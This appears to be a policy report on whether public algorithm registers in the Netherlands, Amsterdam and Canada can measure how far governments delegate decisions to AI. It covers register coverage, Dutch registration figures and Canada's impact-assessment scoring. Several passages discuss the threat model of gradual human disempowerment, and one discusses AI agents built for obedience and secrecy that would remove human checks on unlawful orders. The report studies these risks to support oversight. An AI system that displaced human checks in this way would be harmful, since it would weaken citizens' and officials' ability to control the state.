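# Public registers of automated government decisions as a measure of delegation to AI

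## What a register records and what a measure of delegation needs

A public algorithm register is a list, usually a searchable website, in which government bodies describe the algorithms or artificial intelligence (AI) systems they use. Each entry, or record, covers one system or one use of a system. It gives the system's name and purpose, the office that runs it, and often the data it uses and an address for questions. In the United States, such a list is called an inventory.

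The Dutch government defines "algorithm" broadly on the front page of its national register, as a set of rules and instructions that a computer follows automatically to solve a problem or answer a question. This definition covers both machine learning and rule-based systems, which apply rules people wrote and do not learn from data. Many definitions of AI exclude rule-based systems.

In September 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki became the first cities to publish registers (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026, *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*). The UK introduced a national reporting standard in 2021, and the Netherlands opened its national register in December 2022. By 2024, the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, had mapped 69 active repositories around the world.

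The case for publishing came largely from failures of automated systems. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a risk-scoring algorithm, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised false debts against welfare recipients by averaging their annual income across fortnights. In the UK, an algorithm that estimated grades for pupils who could not sit their exams in 2020 because of COVID favoured private schools and held down results at publicly funded ones. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, cites the Australian and British cases among the reasons for the UK's standard, arguing that secrecy about the algorithms made many such controversies worse. In *About algorithms*, the Dutch government concedes more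 generally that automated government processes have "gone horribly wrong".

Robodebt's central error was a piece of arithmetic, and a register confined to machine learning would have had no entry for it.

Governments set up registers to counter secrecy, not to measure delegation. Someone who looks up a record learns that a system exists and roughly what it is for, but not how much of the state's decision-making it does.

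### Automated decisions and decision support

Most of the decisions at issue are administrative decisions, which a public body makes about a particular person, firm or case, such as granting a benefit or a visa. An administrative decision is automated if it takes effect without a person deciding the individual case, as when a tax office computer assesses a simple return and issues the bill. Decision support is output that a person uses in deciding, such as a score, ranking, summary or recommendation. If the same computer flags a return as suspicious and an inspector then chooses whether to open an audit, the flag is decision support.

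Lawmakers have found it hard to draw the line between automated decisions and decisions that officials make with automated help. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and it counts as significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Parliament put the same test of human involvement into the law-enforcement part of the Data Protection Act 2018, where it has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The test depends largely on what counts as "meaningful". An official who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day is involved, but whether the involvement is meaningful depends on what the official sees, how long they have and whether they ever decide otherwise. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has been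 consulting on how organisations should judge this, in its March 2026 draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*.

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the federal rules apply to a system that replaces or assists an official's judgment. This includes a system that only gives an officer a score or summary to use in deciding, and the software can be anything from fixed rules to advanced AI. A tool that sorts visa applications for an officer who reviews them carefully would therefore fall under Canada's directive, but in the UK the officer's involvement would keep the resulting decisions from counting as "solely automated". Any difference between the two countries in the number of systems covered by these rules would mostly reflect the difference in definitions.

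### Why anyone would want a measure

Administrative decisions are only one part of what a state could hand over. Political delegation, in the wide sense, means passing state decisions, or the work that shapes them, from people to AI systems. It includes drafting a bill and choosing which reports a minister reads.

One reason to track delegation to AI is the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out in January 2025 and in a conference version later that year, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The hypothesis is that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them in each. This can happen without any AI system seizing power. Each replacement can look sensible on its own because the machine is cheaper, faster or better at the job.

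Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve human interests partly because they need people as taxpayers, soldiers, police officers, judges and clerks. This gives ordinary people leverage that doesn't depend on a constitution. A government that relies on its population's earnings has a reason to keep people healthy and educated, and one that relies on human staff has to consider that they may refuse an order, work slowly, resign or talk to a journalist. If AI does the earning and the staffing, both reasons weaken, and this can happen while elections and ministries carry on as before. Kulveit and colleagues add that losses of human influence in different domains may reinforce each other, since economic power shapes culture and political decisions, and cultural change in turn alters economic and political behaviour. In the extreme case, they see an effectively irreversible loss of human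 influence.

They also suggest what one might watch on the political side:

- the complexity of legislation
- the role of AI in legal processes, in the formation of policy and in security bodies
- whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes

These are candidates. Kulveit and colleagues build none of them, and turning any one into a number would take a good deal of work. (RAND, a US research organisation, has proposed formal metrics of who is able to decide.)

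A register could help with some of this list but not all of it. Researchers can study the complexity of legislation from the statute book without a register, and an inventory of software can't show whether elections still change anything. A register ought to be more useful for studying the role of AI in legal processes, policy and security, but the disclosure rules favour other areas. Canada's directive covers only administrative decisions, which leaves out most policy work. The EU's AI Act requires a public database of high-risk systems, but Peljto and colleagues note that systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. That leaves routine administration, such as benefits, permits and licences. It still matters to the argument because the clerks and caseworkers who do this work are among the people whose cooperation a government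 has needed.

### Does delegation weaken political control?

The American legal scholar Cary Coglianese argues in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021) that handing routine government work to machines could benefit the public, because the problem lies with human officials. Thousands of people apply the laws a legislature passes, and each has some discretion to do so lazily, eccentrically or in their own interest. Coglianese cites a study of one US Social Security Administration office where, among the fifteen most active judges, the share of disability claims granted ranged from under 10 percent to over 90 percent. Differences that large are hard to describe as democratic control over who gets a disability benefit. A system that applied one standard to every claimant would carry out the legislature's wishes more faithfully, and it would not take bribes. It would also need its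 goal stated in precise mathematical terms, which might push lawmakers to say more clearly what they want.

Coglianese attaches the condition that the people who design and oversee the system must answer to the public, and that the goals they give it must fit the statute. The question is then whether the office that writes the specification is in control, rather than the caseworker, and the condition does not settle whether anyone in that office is in charge. The argument is also about machine-learning systems that optimise a stated objective. A general-purpose language model that summarises a claimant's file has no objective that anyone derived from the benefits statute, so this part of the argument applies poorly to much of what governments are now buying.

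*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes, objects more directly to Kulveit and colleagues. It argues that if AI systems reliably do what their principals want, the people who hold formal power over the state will keep it. Most citizens might still lose out, but to other people, and the notes argue that this should be called concentration of power. They also argue that handing decisions to AI is not bad in itself if the AI is well aligned and more competent than the officials it replaces. They add that a gradual process gives society time to understand the problem and respond as it emerges, though this is reassuring only if someone is measuring how much is being delegated.

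Legal scholars who worry about the American presidency accept much of the sceptics' premise but reach the opposite conclusion. In the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) points out that one president cannot supervise nearly three million employees, whatever the constitution may permit. AI could change that. An agency could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, then use it to check every memo and draft rule for agreement. Rozenshtein warns that political control of the bureaucracy would then be stronger than it has ever been. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) point out that human subordinates can refuse an unlawful order, that some leak, and that those who obey may face prosecution under a later president. AI agents built for obedience and secrecy would, by default, provide none of these checks.

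O'Keefe and colleagues therefore see the slippage that Coglianese wants to remove as partly a safeguard. The two sides disagree about whether the public is better protected by an administration that obeys elected leaders or by one that can resist them, and counting decisions won't resolve that. But both expect replacing officials to shift power, and both would want to know how far it has gone.

A human signature on a decision also does not guarantee that a person exercised the judgment behind it. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) draws on the history of imperial China, where the emperor kept the final say but could not read everything. Under the Tang dynasty, eunuchs who had begun as messengers gained the power to put some reports first and hold others back, and through it control of much of the government. Niu sees a modern counterpart in software that retrieves and ranks documents, summarises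 the evidence and drafts the recommendation. Approving a polished draft takes less work than reconstructing the record underneath it, so a busy official approves it, and the judgment is formed earlier, while the software is selecting the evidence and drafting the recommendation.

Niu's statistical evidence is weaker than the historical evidence. In a comparison of countries from 2016 to 2024, states with more administrative capacity and more digital government had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of the AI sector. Niu reads this as consistent with failures going unseen inside competent bureaucracies, but those bureaucracies may also fail less. The comparison also covers only the visibility of failures, not who makes the decisions. The mechanism is plausible without this evidence, and it implies that a measure counting only automated decisions would miss a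 good part of the delegation.

### Five questions to put to a register

Whether a register can double as a measure of delegation depends on how well its records answer five questions.

1. *Which decisions does it cover?* The definition of a system does much of the work here. Guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025 give linear and logistic regression as examples of methods that are not AI, Peljto and colleagues report, but count expert systems as AI. A benefits office that scored claimants for fraud risk with a logistic regression could therefore stay out of a register that followed the guidelines, however many claimants it scored. Coverage also depends on which public bodies have to report and which subjects, such as policing, they may leave out.

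2. *How many decisions do people and systems make?* Two numbers are necessary: the decisions in which the system plays a part, and all decisions of that kind, human and automated together. The second is the denominator for a delegation share, the part of all decisions of a given kind that AI makes or in effect settles. Coglianese mentions that the US Social Security Administration handles as many as 2.5 million disability claims a year and uses automated tools to help its appeals judges check the quality of that work. A record that described the tools and omitted how many of the claims they touch would leave a reader unable to tell a marginal aid from a central one.

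3. *What does the system do in them?* It might find documents, summarise a file, predict a risk, recommend an outcome or issue the decision itself. A standard that nine European cities developed together, the Eurocities Algorithmic Transparency Standard, has its users state whether a system is descriptive, diagnostic, predictive or prescriptive. That is a start, although a "predictive" score can settle a case as firmly as a recommendation can if the office refuses everyone above a certain number.

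4. *What does the human do?* "A human makes the final decision" is compatible with an hour's study of the file and with two seconds' glance at a green tick. The most informative single figure would be the override rate, the share of cases in which an official departs from the system's recommendation. Even this needs care. A rate near zero may mean that officials have stopped looking, or it may mean that the system is usually right. To tell these apart one needs the kind of thing Niu proposes that organisations log: what evidence the official saw, what the software left out, which options the screen offered and what happened when someone disagreed.

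5. *Can anyone follow change over time?* Delegation is a process, and a list that shows only today's systems says little about it. Suppose ten new records appear in a year. They could describe ten new systems, or ten old ones that an office has finally got round to reporting. A proposal for a German national register by Lorenz, which Peljto and colleagues use as their yardstick, would deal with this by "bitemporal" records. In database practice the term means that each fact carries two dates, one for when it was true and one for when somebody entered it.

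The answers will depend on what public bodies choose to report, so evidence that doesn't rely on their reporting may be useful. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), a pilot study, argues that official disclosures can be late and selective, and that they capture formal adoption better than daily use. It instead ran public government documents through a commercial detector of AI-written text. The signal was close to zero in all sources for 2021. By 2026, four of the ten sources, which include Chinese government-related ones, showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing. This method is a fair check on the fifth question because nobody has to volunteer the information. It doesn't help with the fourth, because a detector can't show how much thought an official gave to a paragraph that a language model wrote.

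### Counting systems and counting decisions

Counting the records is the easiest way to use a register, but the count is a poor guide to delegation. In an invented country, for example, the benefits office runs one system that grants or refuses housing allowance without an official looking at the individual case. The system decides one million of the four million claims each year, and officials decide the rest. Elsewhere in the government, fifty small offices each run a tool that drafts replies to emails, and staff edit and send every reply. In the second year, the benefits office extends its system to more complicated claims, and ten more offices buy an email tool.

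| | Systems in the register, year 1 | Systems in the register, year 2 | Claims settled without an official, year 1 | Claims settled without an official, year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits office | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Offices with email tools | 50 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The email offices account for nearly all of the government AI records in the country's register, and for all of the year's growth in them. But the benefits office accounts for all of the decisions delegated to AI. Two million claims a year passed from people to a machine there, and the office's number of records did not change.

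The invented numbers are extreme, but real registers have the same weakness, and their records also don't all stand for the same kind of thing. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, collected 8,368 records from registers and inventories covering 72 countries. Some sources list systems, others list use cases or applications, and the same system can appear in more than one source. Das and Guha therefore decline to treat a row as a comparable measure of AI adoption. If records are simply counted, an agency that splits one fraud-detection platform into six use cases will look six times as automated as a neighbour that reports the platform once.

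A single record can also err in the other direction. A register might have one entry for a general office assistant that comes with a software subscription and is open to every caseworker in a ministry. Some caseworkers will use it to correct their spelling, and others may paste in a claimant's file and ask what to decide, but the record will look the same either way.

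## The Amsterdam and Dutch national registers

### Eight entries in two cities

Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, counted only eight entries in the registers that Amsterdam and Helsinki opened in September 2020. Helsinki's five mostly described chatbots for city services. Amsterdam's three described vehicles that use object detection to check parked cars, software that uses keywords in residents' complaints about public space to send each complaint to the right department, and a model that estimated how likely it was that someone was illegally letting a home to tourists. Each entry briefly explained how and why the city used the system.

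Cath and Jansen objected that these were mostly harmless uses and that the dangerous ones were missing. Neither city's register had an entry on welfare or law enforcement, the uses the Dutch were arguing about. In February 2020 a court had ruled against SyRI, a welfare fraud detection system whose workings the government had largely kept secret. Amnesty International published a report on predictive policing in the Netherlands the same year. Cath and Jansen doubted that a system like SyRI would have appeared in a voluntary register, and they expected governments to keep leaving out the most sensitive uses for political reasons.

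They also objected that the register covered only the city's own systems. The parking entry left out the scanning vehicles that private companies ran in Amsterdam, and an entry on crowd monitoring left out police trials of facial recognition in the same places. The register would have misled a resident who used it to find out who was watching the streets. Cath and Jansen called this "ethics theater", by analogy with visible security measures that do little to protect people.

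Cath and Jansen were replying to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had praised the registers in an editorial letter within a month of their launch. Floridi argued that a short list can grow, because a city can easily add more services, and that officials act differently when they know that "someone may be watching". They answered that people had been watching Dutch government algorithms for years before there was a register, usually with too little money, and that the new entries contained too little information to hold anyone to account. Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's work on digital rights and ethics, makes a version of Floridi's second argument in Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026). She argues that describing an algorithm in public pushes an organisation to keep checking it against current law.

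The list has grown, as Floridi said it could. Amsterdam merged its register into the national one on 1 January 2025, and by 5 June 2026 it had 69 descriptions there, more than any other municipality, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). The dashboard gives only a count for each municipality, so it doesn't show whether the 69 include sensitive uses such as Amsterdam's pilot of an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud.

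Cath and Jansen's prediction still looks too strong. In 2021 Amsterdam's register already included the model for illegal holiday lets, a risk score aimed at individual residents. By 2025 the Sociale Verzekeringsbank, the national agency that pays state pensions and child benefit, had published both of the algorithms it uses to select cases by risk.

### A register that no general law requires

The Dutch government opened a national register in December 2022 at parliament's request, and parliament has complained about its gaps ever since. No general law obliges public bodies to use it. Such a law was planned for a while, and Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, recorded an expectation that registration would become mandatory by 2025. In January of that year, MPs asked the government to look into a statutory duty. State Secretary van Marum replied in September in a letter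 from the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). Van Marum thought a duty premature and preferred to rely on standards that IT auditors could check and on agreements within government.

Dutch ministries promised to register all their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025 and to add new ones straight away. Parliament also asked each ministry for a plan to register other algorithms that affect people. In July 2026 the government repeated, in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), that central government would register its risk-selection algorithms by the end of the year. A ministry that registers nothing therefore breaks a commitment to parliament, while municipalities are only encouraged to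 register.

Each description goes into one of three categories. High-risk AI systems are those the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk. Impactful algorithms are other algorithms that directly affect people, including most of those used for risk selection. The rest count as "other", and agencies publish them for reasons such as openness. On 5 June 2026 the register had 41 high-risk systems, 653 impactful algorithms and 757 others.

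The labels are hard to rely on because organisations classify their own systems. In April 2026, the Algorithm Register listed a trial of Microsoft's Copilot office assistant as impactful, along with software that analyses satellite databases to prevent radio interference. It listed a system that automatically records the hearings of an objections committee as "other", although what goes into that record may matter a good deal to the person objecting.

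The supervisors worry more about errors in the other direction. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. The data protection authority has found that they often label AI systems as mere algorithms (MLex, *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government*, 2026), which excludes those systems from the 41.

### What an entry contains

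Entries follow a common template, publication standard 1.0. The summary at the top gives a short description, the category, the type of impact assessment, the date of the last change and the status, such as "in use" or "in development".

A full entry can give much more detail. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines one from an unnamed Dutch municipality whose register follows the goals of the national one. The entry covers Avola, a tool caseworkers use to work out whether someone qualifies for welfare benefits. It describes the data Avola uses, the articles of law it applies, the caseworker's discretion over the final decision, and how to complain or ask for documents.

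Organisations don't fill in every field. Of the first ten entries on the national list in mid-April 2026, seven had an empty impact assessment field, including one for a high-risk recruitment system. An empty field could mean that the organisation did no assessment, or that it did one but didn't record it in the register.

Avola also illustrates why the register includes rule-based systems. Its developers turned welfare law into rules for a computer, and legal experts checked the result. The process involves no machine learning, but its output directly affects whether someone gets an income. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026), in *Netherlands*, a survey of the Dutch law on automated decisions, report that rule-based decisions with no human in the loop come mainly from agencies that issue them in large numbers, such as the tax administration and the student finance agency. Self-learning systems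 are still fairly rare in Dutch government by comparison. A register limited to machine learning would therefore miss much of the government's automated decision-making.

The wide definition makes it harder to measure delegation to AI in particular. The high-risk category contains only AI, but the other two, which hold 97 percent of the entries, mix AI with ordinary rules. A reader would have to read each entry's description to tell a language model from a tax formula.

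### The health inspectorate's decision tree

One of the impactful algorithms belongs to the IGJ, the Dutch health inspectorate. A new care provider registers with the CIBG, an agency of the health ministry, and fills in a form, which goes to the inspectorate and into a system called NiZo. There, a decision tree helps rank new providers by priority. A decision tree is a fixed series of questions in which each answer determines the next question or the result. In NiZo, the questions come from business rules that people wrote, and the result prompts the inspectorate to send requests. The system is in use, and the inspectorate has done a data protection impact assessment. The entry was last edited on 16 April 2026.

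The tree affects which providers inspectors look at first and, if there are more new providers than they can handle, which ones nobody looks at for a long time. Setting those priorities is a form of administrative judgment, even though officials still make every formal decision, including whether to license or close a provider.

The summary lacks the figures needed to measure delegation: how many providers register each year, how many of them the tree puts near the top, and how often inspectors depart from its order. If the inspectorate replaced the rules with a machine-learning model, the summary might show only a later date and a few changed words.

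### What the growth measures

There were 675 descriptions at the start of 2025. The dashboard shows 1,034 in July 2025 and 1,421 in April 2026, a rise of 37 percent in nine months. By 5 June 2026 there were 1,450, and the interior ministry is aiming for 1,600 in 2026. On its own, this growth makes it look as if the government is automating fast.

The monthly figures suggest that deadlines contributed heavily to the register's growth. The register grew by 53 descriptions in October 2025, by 62 in November and by 81 in December, when the ministries' deadline for registering high-risk systems fell. It grew by 34 in January 2026 and by fewer in each of the next four months. High-risk systems can account for only part of the December peak, since there are only 41 of them. But at least one ministry, economic affairs, had set itself the same deadline for completing its inventories and publishing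 other algorithms.

Letters to parliament from 2025 show the backlog. *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2025) covers the bodies under the economic affairs ministry, and a letter from the finance minister and state secretary (Heinen and van Oostenbruggen, 2025) covers those under the finance ministry.

| Body | Algorithms it had identified | Number published |
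| --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | 38 | 9 |
| Authority for Consumers and Markets | about 50 | 2 |
| Benefits agency | 46, of which 26 are clusters | 5 |
| Finance ministry, policy department | 19 | 10 |

The Netherlands Enterprise Agency, which handles business subsidies, is the clearest case of register entries increasing without any new automation. It had four entries until a task force looked for algorithms that were already running. The task force found 38, and the agency published nine of them, which brought its total to 13.

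The benefits agency is a more uncomfortable case because it pays childcare benefit. Four years after the government collapsed over that benefit, the agency had published five of its algorithms. It blamed the delay on a staff shortage and on new developments in its algorithms, so some of the automation was new and was slowing registration.

Some entries describe almost no activity. The thousandth entry was for an AI pilot at the Copyright Monitoring Board, a small supervisory body. Its director said in Digital Government's *1000th algorithm published in Algorithm Register* (2025) that the board had not yet used AI in its supervision and wanted to gain some experience.

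Other entries describe the same product. According to the Algorithm Register's *Release notes*, organisations can start from templates for common products, such as a tool that anonymises documents. If forty municipalities buy that tool, the register can gain forty entries for it. That count is right for some purposes, since forty offices have changed how they work, but it overstates the number of different systems.

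Some evidence from outside the register also points to new automation. Verboeket and van den Brink cite three research scans of AI in Dutch public services, which found 74 applications in 2019, 165 in 2021 and 266 in 2024. The researchers may have become better at searching, and even the last scan probably missed many applications, because national bodies alone reported 433 systems to the Court of Audit that year. Dutch government is very likely using more AI than it did, but the register's growth can't show how much more, because late registration, pilots and repeated products also raise the total.

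### How much is missing

Measuring a register's coverage requires a separate count of systems. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 national bodies which AI systems they used or had used. All 70 answered, naming 433 systems in total. About 5 percent of these, or roughly 22, were in the register. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities and risks of more than half of the systems.

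The 5 percent figure is harsh, because the 433 systems included 167 experiments and not every system had to be registered. Only 120 were in regular use at the time, according to *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, the Algemene Rekenkamer's full report in Dutch. Even if all 22 registered systems were among those 120, the register would have covered only 18 percent of the systems in use.

The police reported the most AI systems in central government, 23, followed by the employee insurance agency with 10, according to DataGuidance's summary of the report, *Netherlands*. Policing is one of the two fields that Cath and Jansen had found missing from the city registers.

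The number of descriptions has more than doubled since then. Dividing the new total by the old 433 would not give a valid coverage rate, because the total includes entries from municipalities and entries for rule-based systems, and the number of AI systems has surely changed too. A new rate would require a second census.

The interior ministry asked the government's internal auditors to test the quality and completeness of registrations. By April 2026, Digital Government described the work more narrowly, as a study of how organisations experience publishing and how consistently they complete their entries. Auditors checking entries for empty fields won't find systems that organisations never registered.

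Despite this growth, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gave registration the lowest of its four ratings, "insufficient progress", in its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), presented in March. It had given the same rating the previous summer. The authority says registration is barely mandatory or not mandatory at all, so the public can see only a selection of algorithms. It wants public bodies to be required to register their algorithms soon.

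Van Marum argues for waiting on the grounds that audits and agreements will lead organisations to register anyway, and the figures for 2025 give that some support. But the authority has the better argument where measurement is concerned, because a voluntary list would be enough if the missing systems resembled the published ones, and there is good reason to think they don't.

### Box-ticking that may do some good

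For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people and analysed 33 policy documents. The interviewees came from Dutch public organisations that develop registers and from the oversight authorities and civil society watchdogs that should be reading them. Nieuwenhuizen found that public organisations disclose selectively, as critics had claimed, and that the oversight authorities and watchdogs did not consider the registers useful.

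This is a problem for Floridi's defence, because the people most likely to monitor the registers had found little in them worth examining. Yet Nieuwenhuizen's interviews also suggested that the registers may have a disciplining effect on the organisations that fill them in. She concludes that the registers are not currently a meaningful tool for transparency but are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for those organisations.

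Registering algorithms could plausibly make officials reflect on how they use them. According to the economic affairs ministry, an organisation first lists all its algorithms, then decides how risky each one is and which ones belong in the register, and only then writes, checks and publishes the descriptions. Whoever describes a system has to find out what it does, and may discover that nobody has assessed it. Suzie Kewal, who heads AI and algorithm policy at the interior ministry, hopes that registration will lead organisations to ask whether they should stop using some systems.

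Nieuwenhuizen describes the effect as potential, and interviews can't establish its size. Officials who have spent months on a register also have a motive to believe the work was worthwhile. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency's case at least shows that compiling a register can uncover things an organisation had not recorded, and that agencies' internal lists can be much fuller than what they publish. A researcher measuring delegation in the Netherlands might do better to ask for those lists than to download the register.

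### The Dutch register and the five questions

The national register defines "algorithm" about as broadly as possible and is open to any public body, but in practice its coverage depends on which ones choose to take part. By June 2026, 513 organisations had joined, but Maastricht and Zwolle were among those that had published nothing, and 22 of the 25 regional public health services had not joined.

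Agencies may also withhold details of their fraud detection systems, or leave a system out of the register, if publication would help people cheat. The interior ministry set out this exception in November 2025, in a second *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), and said that agencies must be able to justify using it. The Authority for Consumers and Markets, which enforces competition law, told Digital Government that it describes some of its algorithms only in broad terms for a similar reason. The exception is sensible, but it applies to the systems that Cath and Jansen expected to stay hidden.

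The register doesn't show how many decisions people and systems make. Neither its summary fields nor the Avola entry includes a case count, so there is no numerator or denominator for calculating a delegation share.

The entries are most useful for finding out what a system does. Their descriptions show that NiZo ranks care providers, Avola works out eligibility, and a municipal system checks residents' online declarations so that simple requests go through faster. But this information is in free text. The three categories sort systems by legal risk and effect on people, so a tool that decides and a tool that advises can both be "impactful".

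A register entry may describe the official's intended role, as the one for Avola does, but it does not show whether officials exercise the discretion it describes. In a 2018 survey cited by Verboeket and van den Brink, many Dutch public bodies stressed that a civil servant always reviews an algorithm's output or investigates further before deciding. The register gives no override rates that would help check this.

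In risk selection, as the Dutch interior ministry explains it, software flags files that may contain errors or fraud, and an employee chooses which to examine, depending partly on available staff time. If the check finds something wrong, the agency can cut a payment or impose a fine. The ministry follows the data protection authority's reading of the law and does not treat the flag as an automated decision, provided that a person intervenes meaningfully before anything with legal effect happens.

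That is a fair account of what happens to people the software flags, but there may be no human step for the others, and the software largely determines that they are left alone. In a position paper for the Dutch senate, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) made the general point that algorithms, and therefore the people who develop them, increasingly determine what used to be left to officials' discretion.

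Readers can follow change over time to some extent. The dashboard gives monthly totals for the past year, and each entry shows when it was last changed. The municipality with the Avola entry lists two decommissioned systems alongside the 18 in use, which is good practice because it preserves a history.

Amsterdam was less careful in 2021, when two entries disappeared from its list. Cath and Jansen found no explanation, though one of the entries, for a system that monitored distances between people during the pandemic, was still on the website for anyone who had the address. The national register now saves a draft each time an organisation edits a description, so the organisation can return to an earlier version. If the public could also see those versions and the date each system came into use, the Dutch register would come close to the bitemporal records Lorenz proposed for Germany.

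## Canada's directive, impact assessments and AI register

Canada's federal government has two instruments, whereas the Dutch government keeps one list for everything from fixed rules to language models. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, requires departments to assess any system that takes or supports an administrative decision and to publish the result. The AI Register, released in November 2025, lists AI systems of every kind, including many that play no part in administrative decisions. The assessments come closer to recording who decides, but the register covers more systems.

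### Which decisions the directive covers

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sets management rules for federal departments. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers administrative decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive applies to systems that help with a decision as well as those that make the final one. Examples in the Government of Canada's scope guide include résumé screeners, tools that match a client's data across several sources, and chatbots that recommend a course of action to an officer.

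Launching an investigation into someone's conduct also counts as an administrative decision, so a tool that helps officials choose whom to investigate needs an assessment. The Dutch government, by contrast, treats a fraud flag as a step before the decision, provided that a person then looks at the file.

Some simple systems with large effects fall outside the directive. The guide excludes software that automates a calculation or applies a straightforward criterion written in law, such as a minimum age of 18, on the grounds that it doesn't replace anyone's judgment. Australia's Robodebt would have been hard to classify under this rule, because averaging a person's income is a calculation, but officials used it in place of finding out what the person had actually earned. The guide also excludes research, brainstorming and drafting documents. It suggests that departments follow the directive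 voluntarily when AI supports policy decisions.

About 97 institutions must comply with the directive. The biggest omission is probably the Canada Revenue Agency, which is exempt under its governing law. Tax offices decide large numbers of cases, often without human involvement, as in the Netherlands. National security systems are also exempt, although the guide encourages departments to meet as many of the requirements as they safely can.

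The directive applies only to systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020. Older systems are also exempt until the department significantly modifies them, for example by improving their analytical capabilities or using them on a new population of clients. Routine maintenance isn't a significant modification, and neither is retraining a model if its capabilities stay much the same. Some federal AI systems date back to 1994, so the exemption may cover the systems that have had the longest time to take over work from officials.

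It also distorts any trend in the number of assessments. A department that upgrades a fraud model from 2015 has to file its first assessment for it, so a researcher counting assessments would record the upgraded model as a new automated system.

### What the amendments changed

The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended the directive to decisions about the government's own staff, such as hiring, performance management and security screening. They also required departments to publish each impact assessment before launching the system, and added a question to the assessment about the reasons for automating.

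The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments document every time a person overrides the system, along with complaints and unexpected impacts, and use these records to correct problems. It also proposed that a senior official sign a summary of compliance for each system, that the secretariat publish a yearly digest of departments' reporting, and that departments notify clients about even the lowest-risk systems.

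The secretariat appears to have adopted at least some of its 2024 proposals. Its assessment questionnaire had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions in 2024, and now has 65 and 41. The current instructions also refer to a duty to approve assessments and a second reporting requirement, which were in the 2024 proposals but not in the 2023 text. There is weaker evidence that the secretariat adopted the proposed clause on overrides. The section numbers have shifted as they would if that clause had been added where the secretariat proposed, but a different clause could have caused the shift.

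If departments now document overrides, they are collecting data that could be used to calculate an override rate, but the proposal did not require them to publish it.

### How the assessment produces a score

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire that a department fills in about its own system. The department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, and publishes the second version. The answers add points to two separate totals.

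| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation areas** | **41** | **77** |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the risk points to get the raw impact score, out of 169.
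2. Add up the mitigation points, out of 77. Consulting people, checking data quality, keeping audit trails and protecting privacy all earn points here.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80 percent of its maximum, which takes 62 points, deduct 15 percent from the raw impact score. Otherwise leave it alone. The result is the current score.
4. Express the score as a percentage of the maximum and read off the level. Up to 25 percent is level I, up to 50 percent level II, up to 75 percent level III, and anything higher level IV.

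A department with 61 mitigation points therefore gets the same score as a department with none.

The questionnaire's questions about data can add 55 points to a system's score, while the single question about the administrative decision itself can add only eight. A system that uses sensitive personal data from many sources can therefore score high even if it does little with the data. The secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, so a system can get a lower impact level because a department knows less about it.

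These choices are reasonable for a tool that manages risk, except perhaps the last, but the level they produce is a poor measure of how much work has passed from officials to machines.

### When a person must decide

The level determines what the department has to do. The table below gives the rules on final decisions and approval in the 2023 text of the directive.

| Level | Impact | Final decision | Approval needed to run the system |
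| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Little or none | The system may make it without direct human involvement | None |
| II | Moderate | The system may make it without direct human involvement | None |
| III | High | A person must make it | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high | A person must make it | The Treasury Board |

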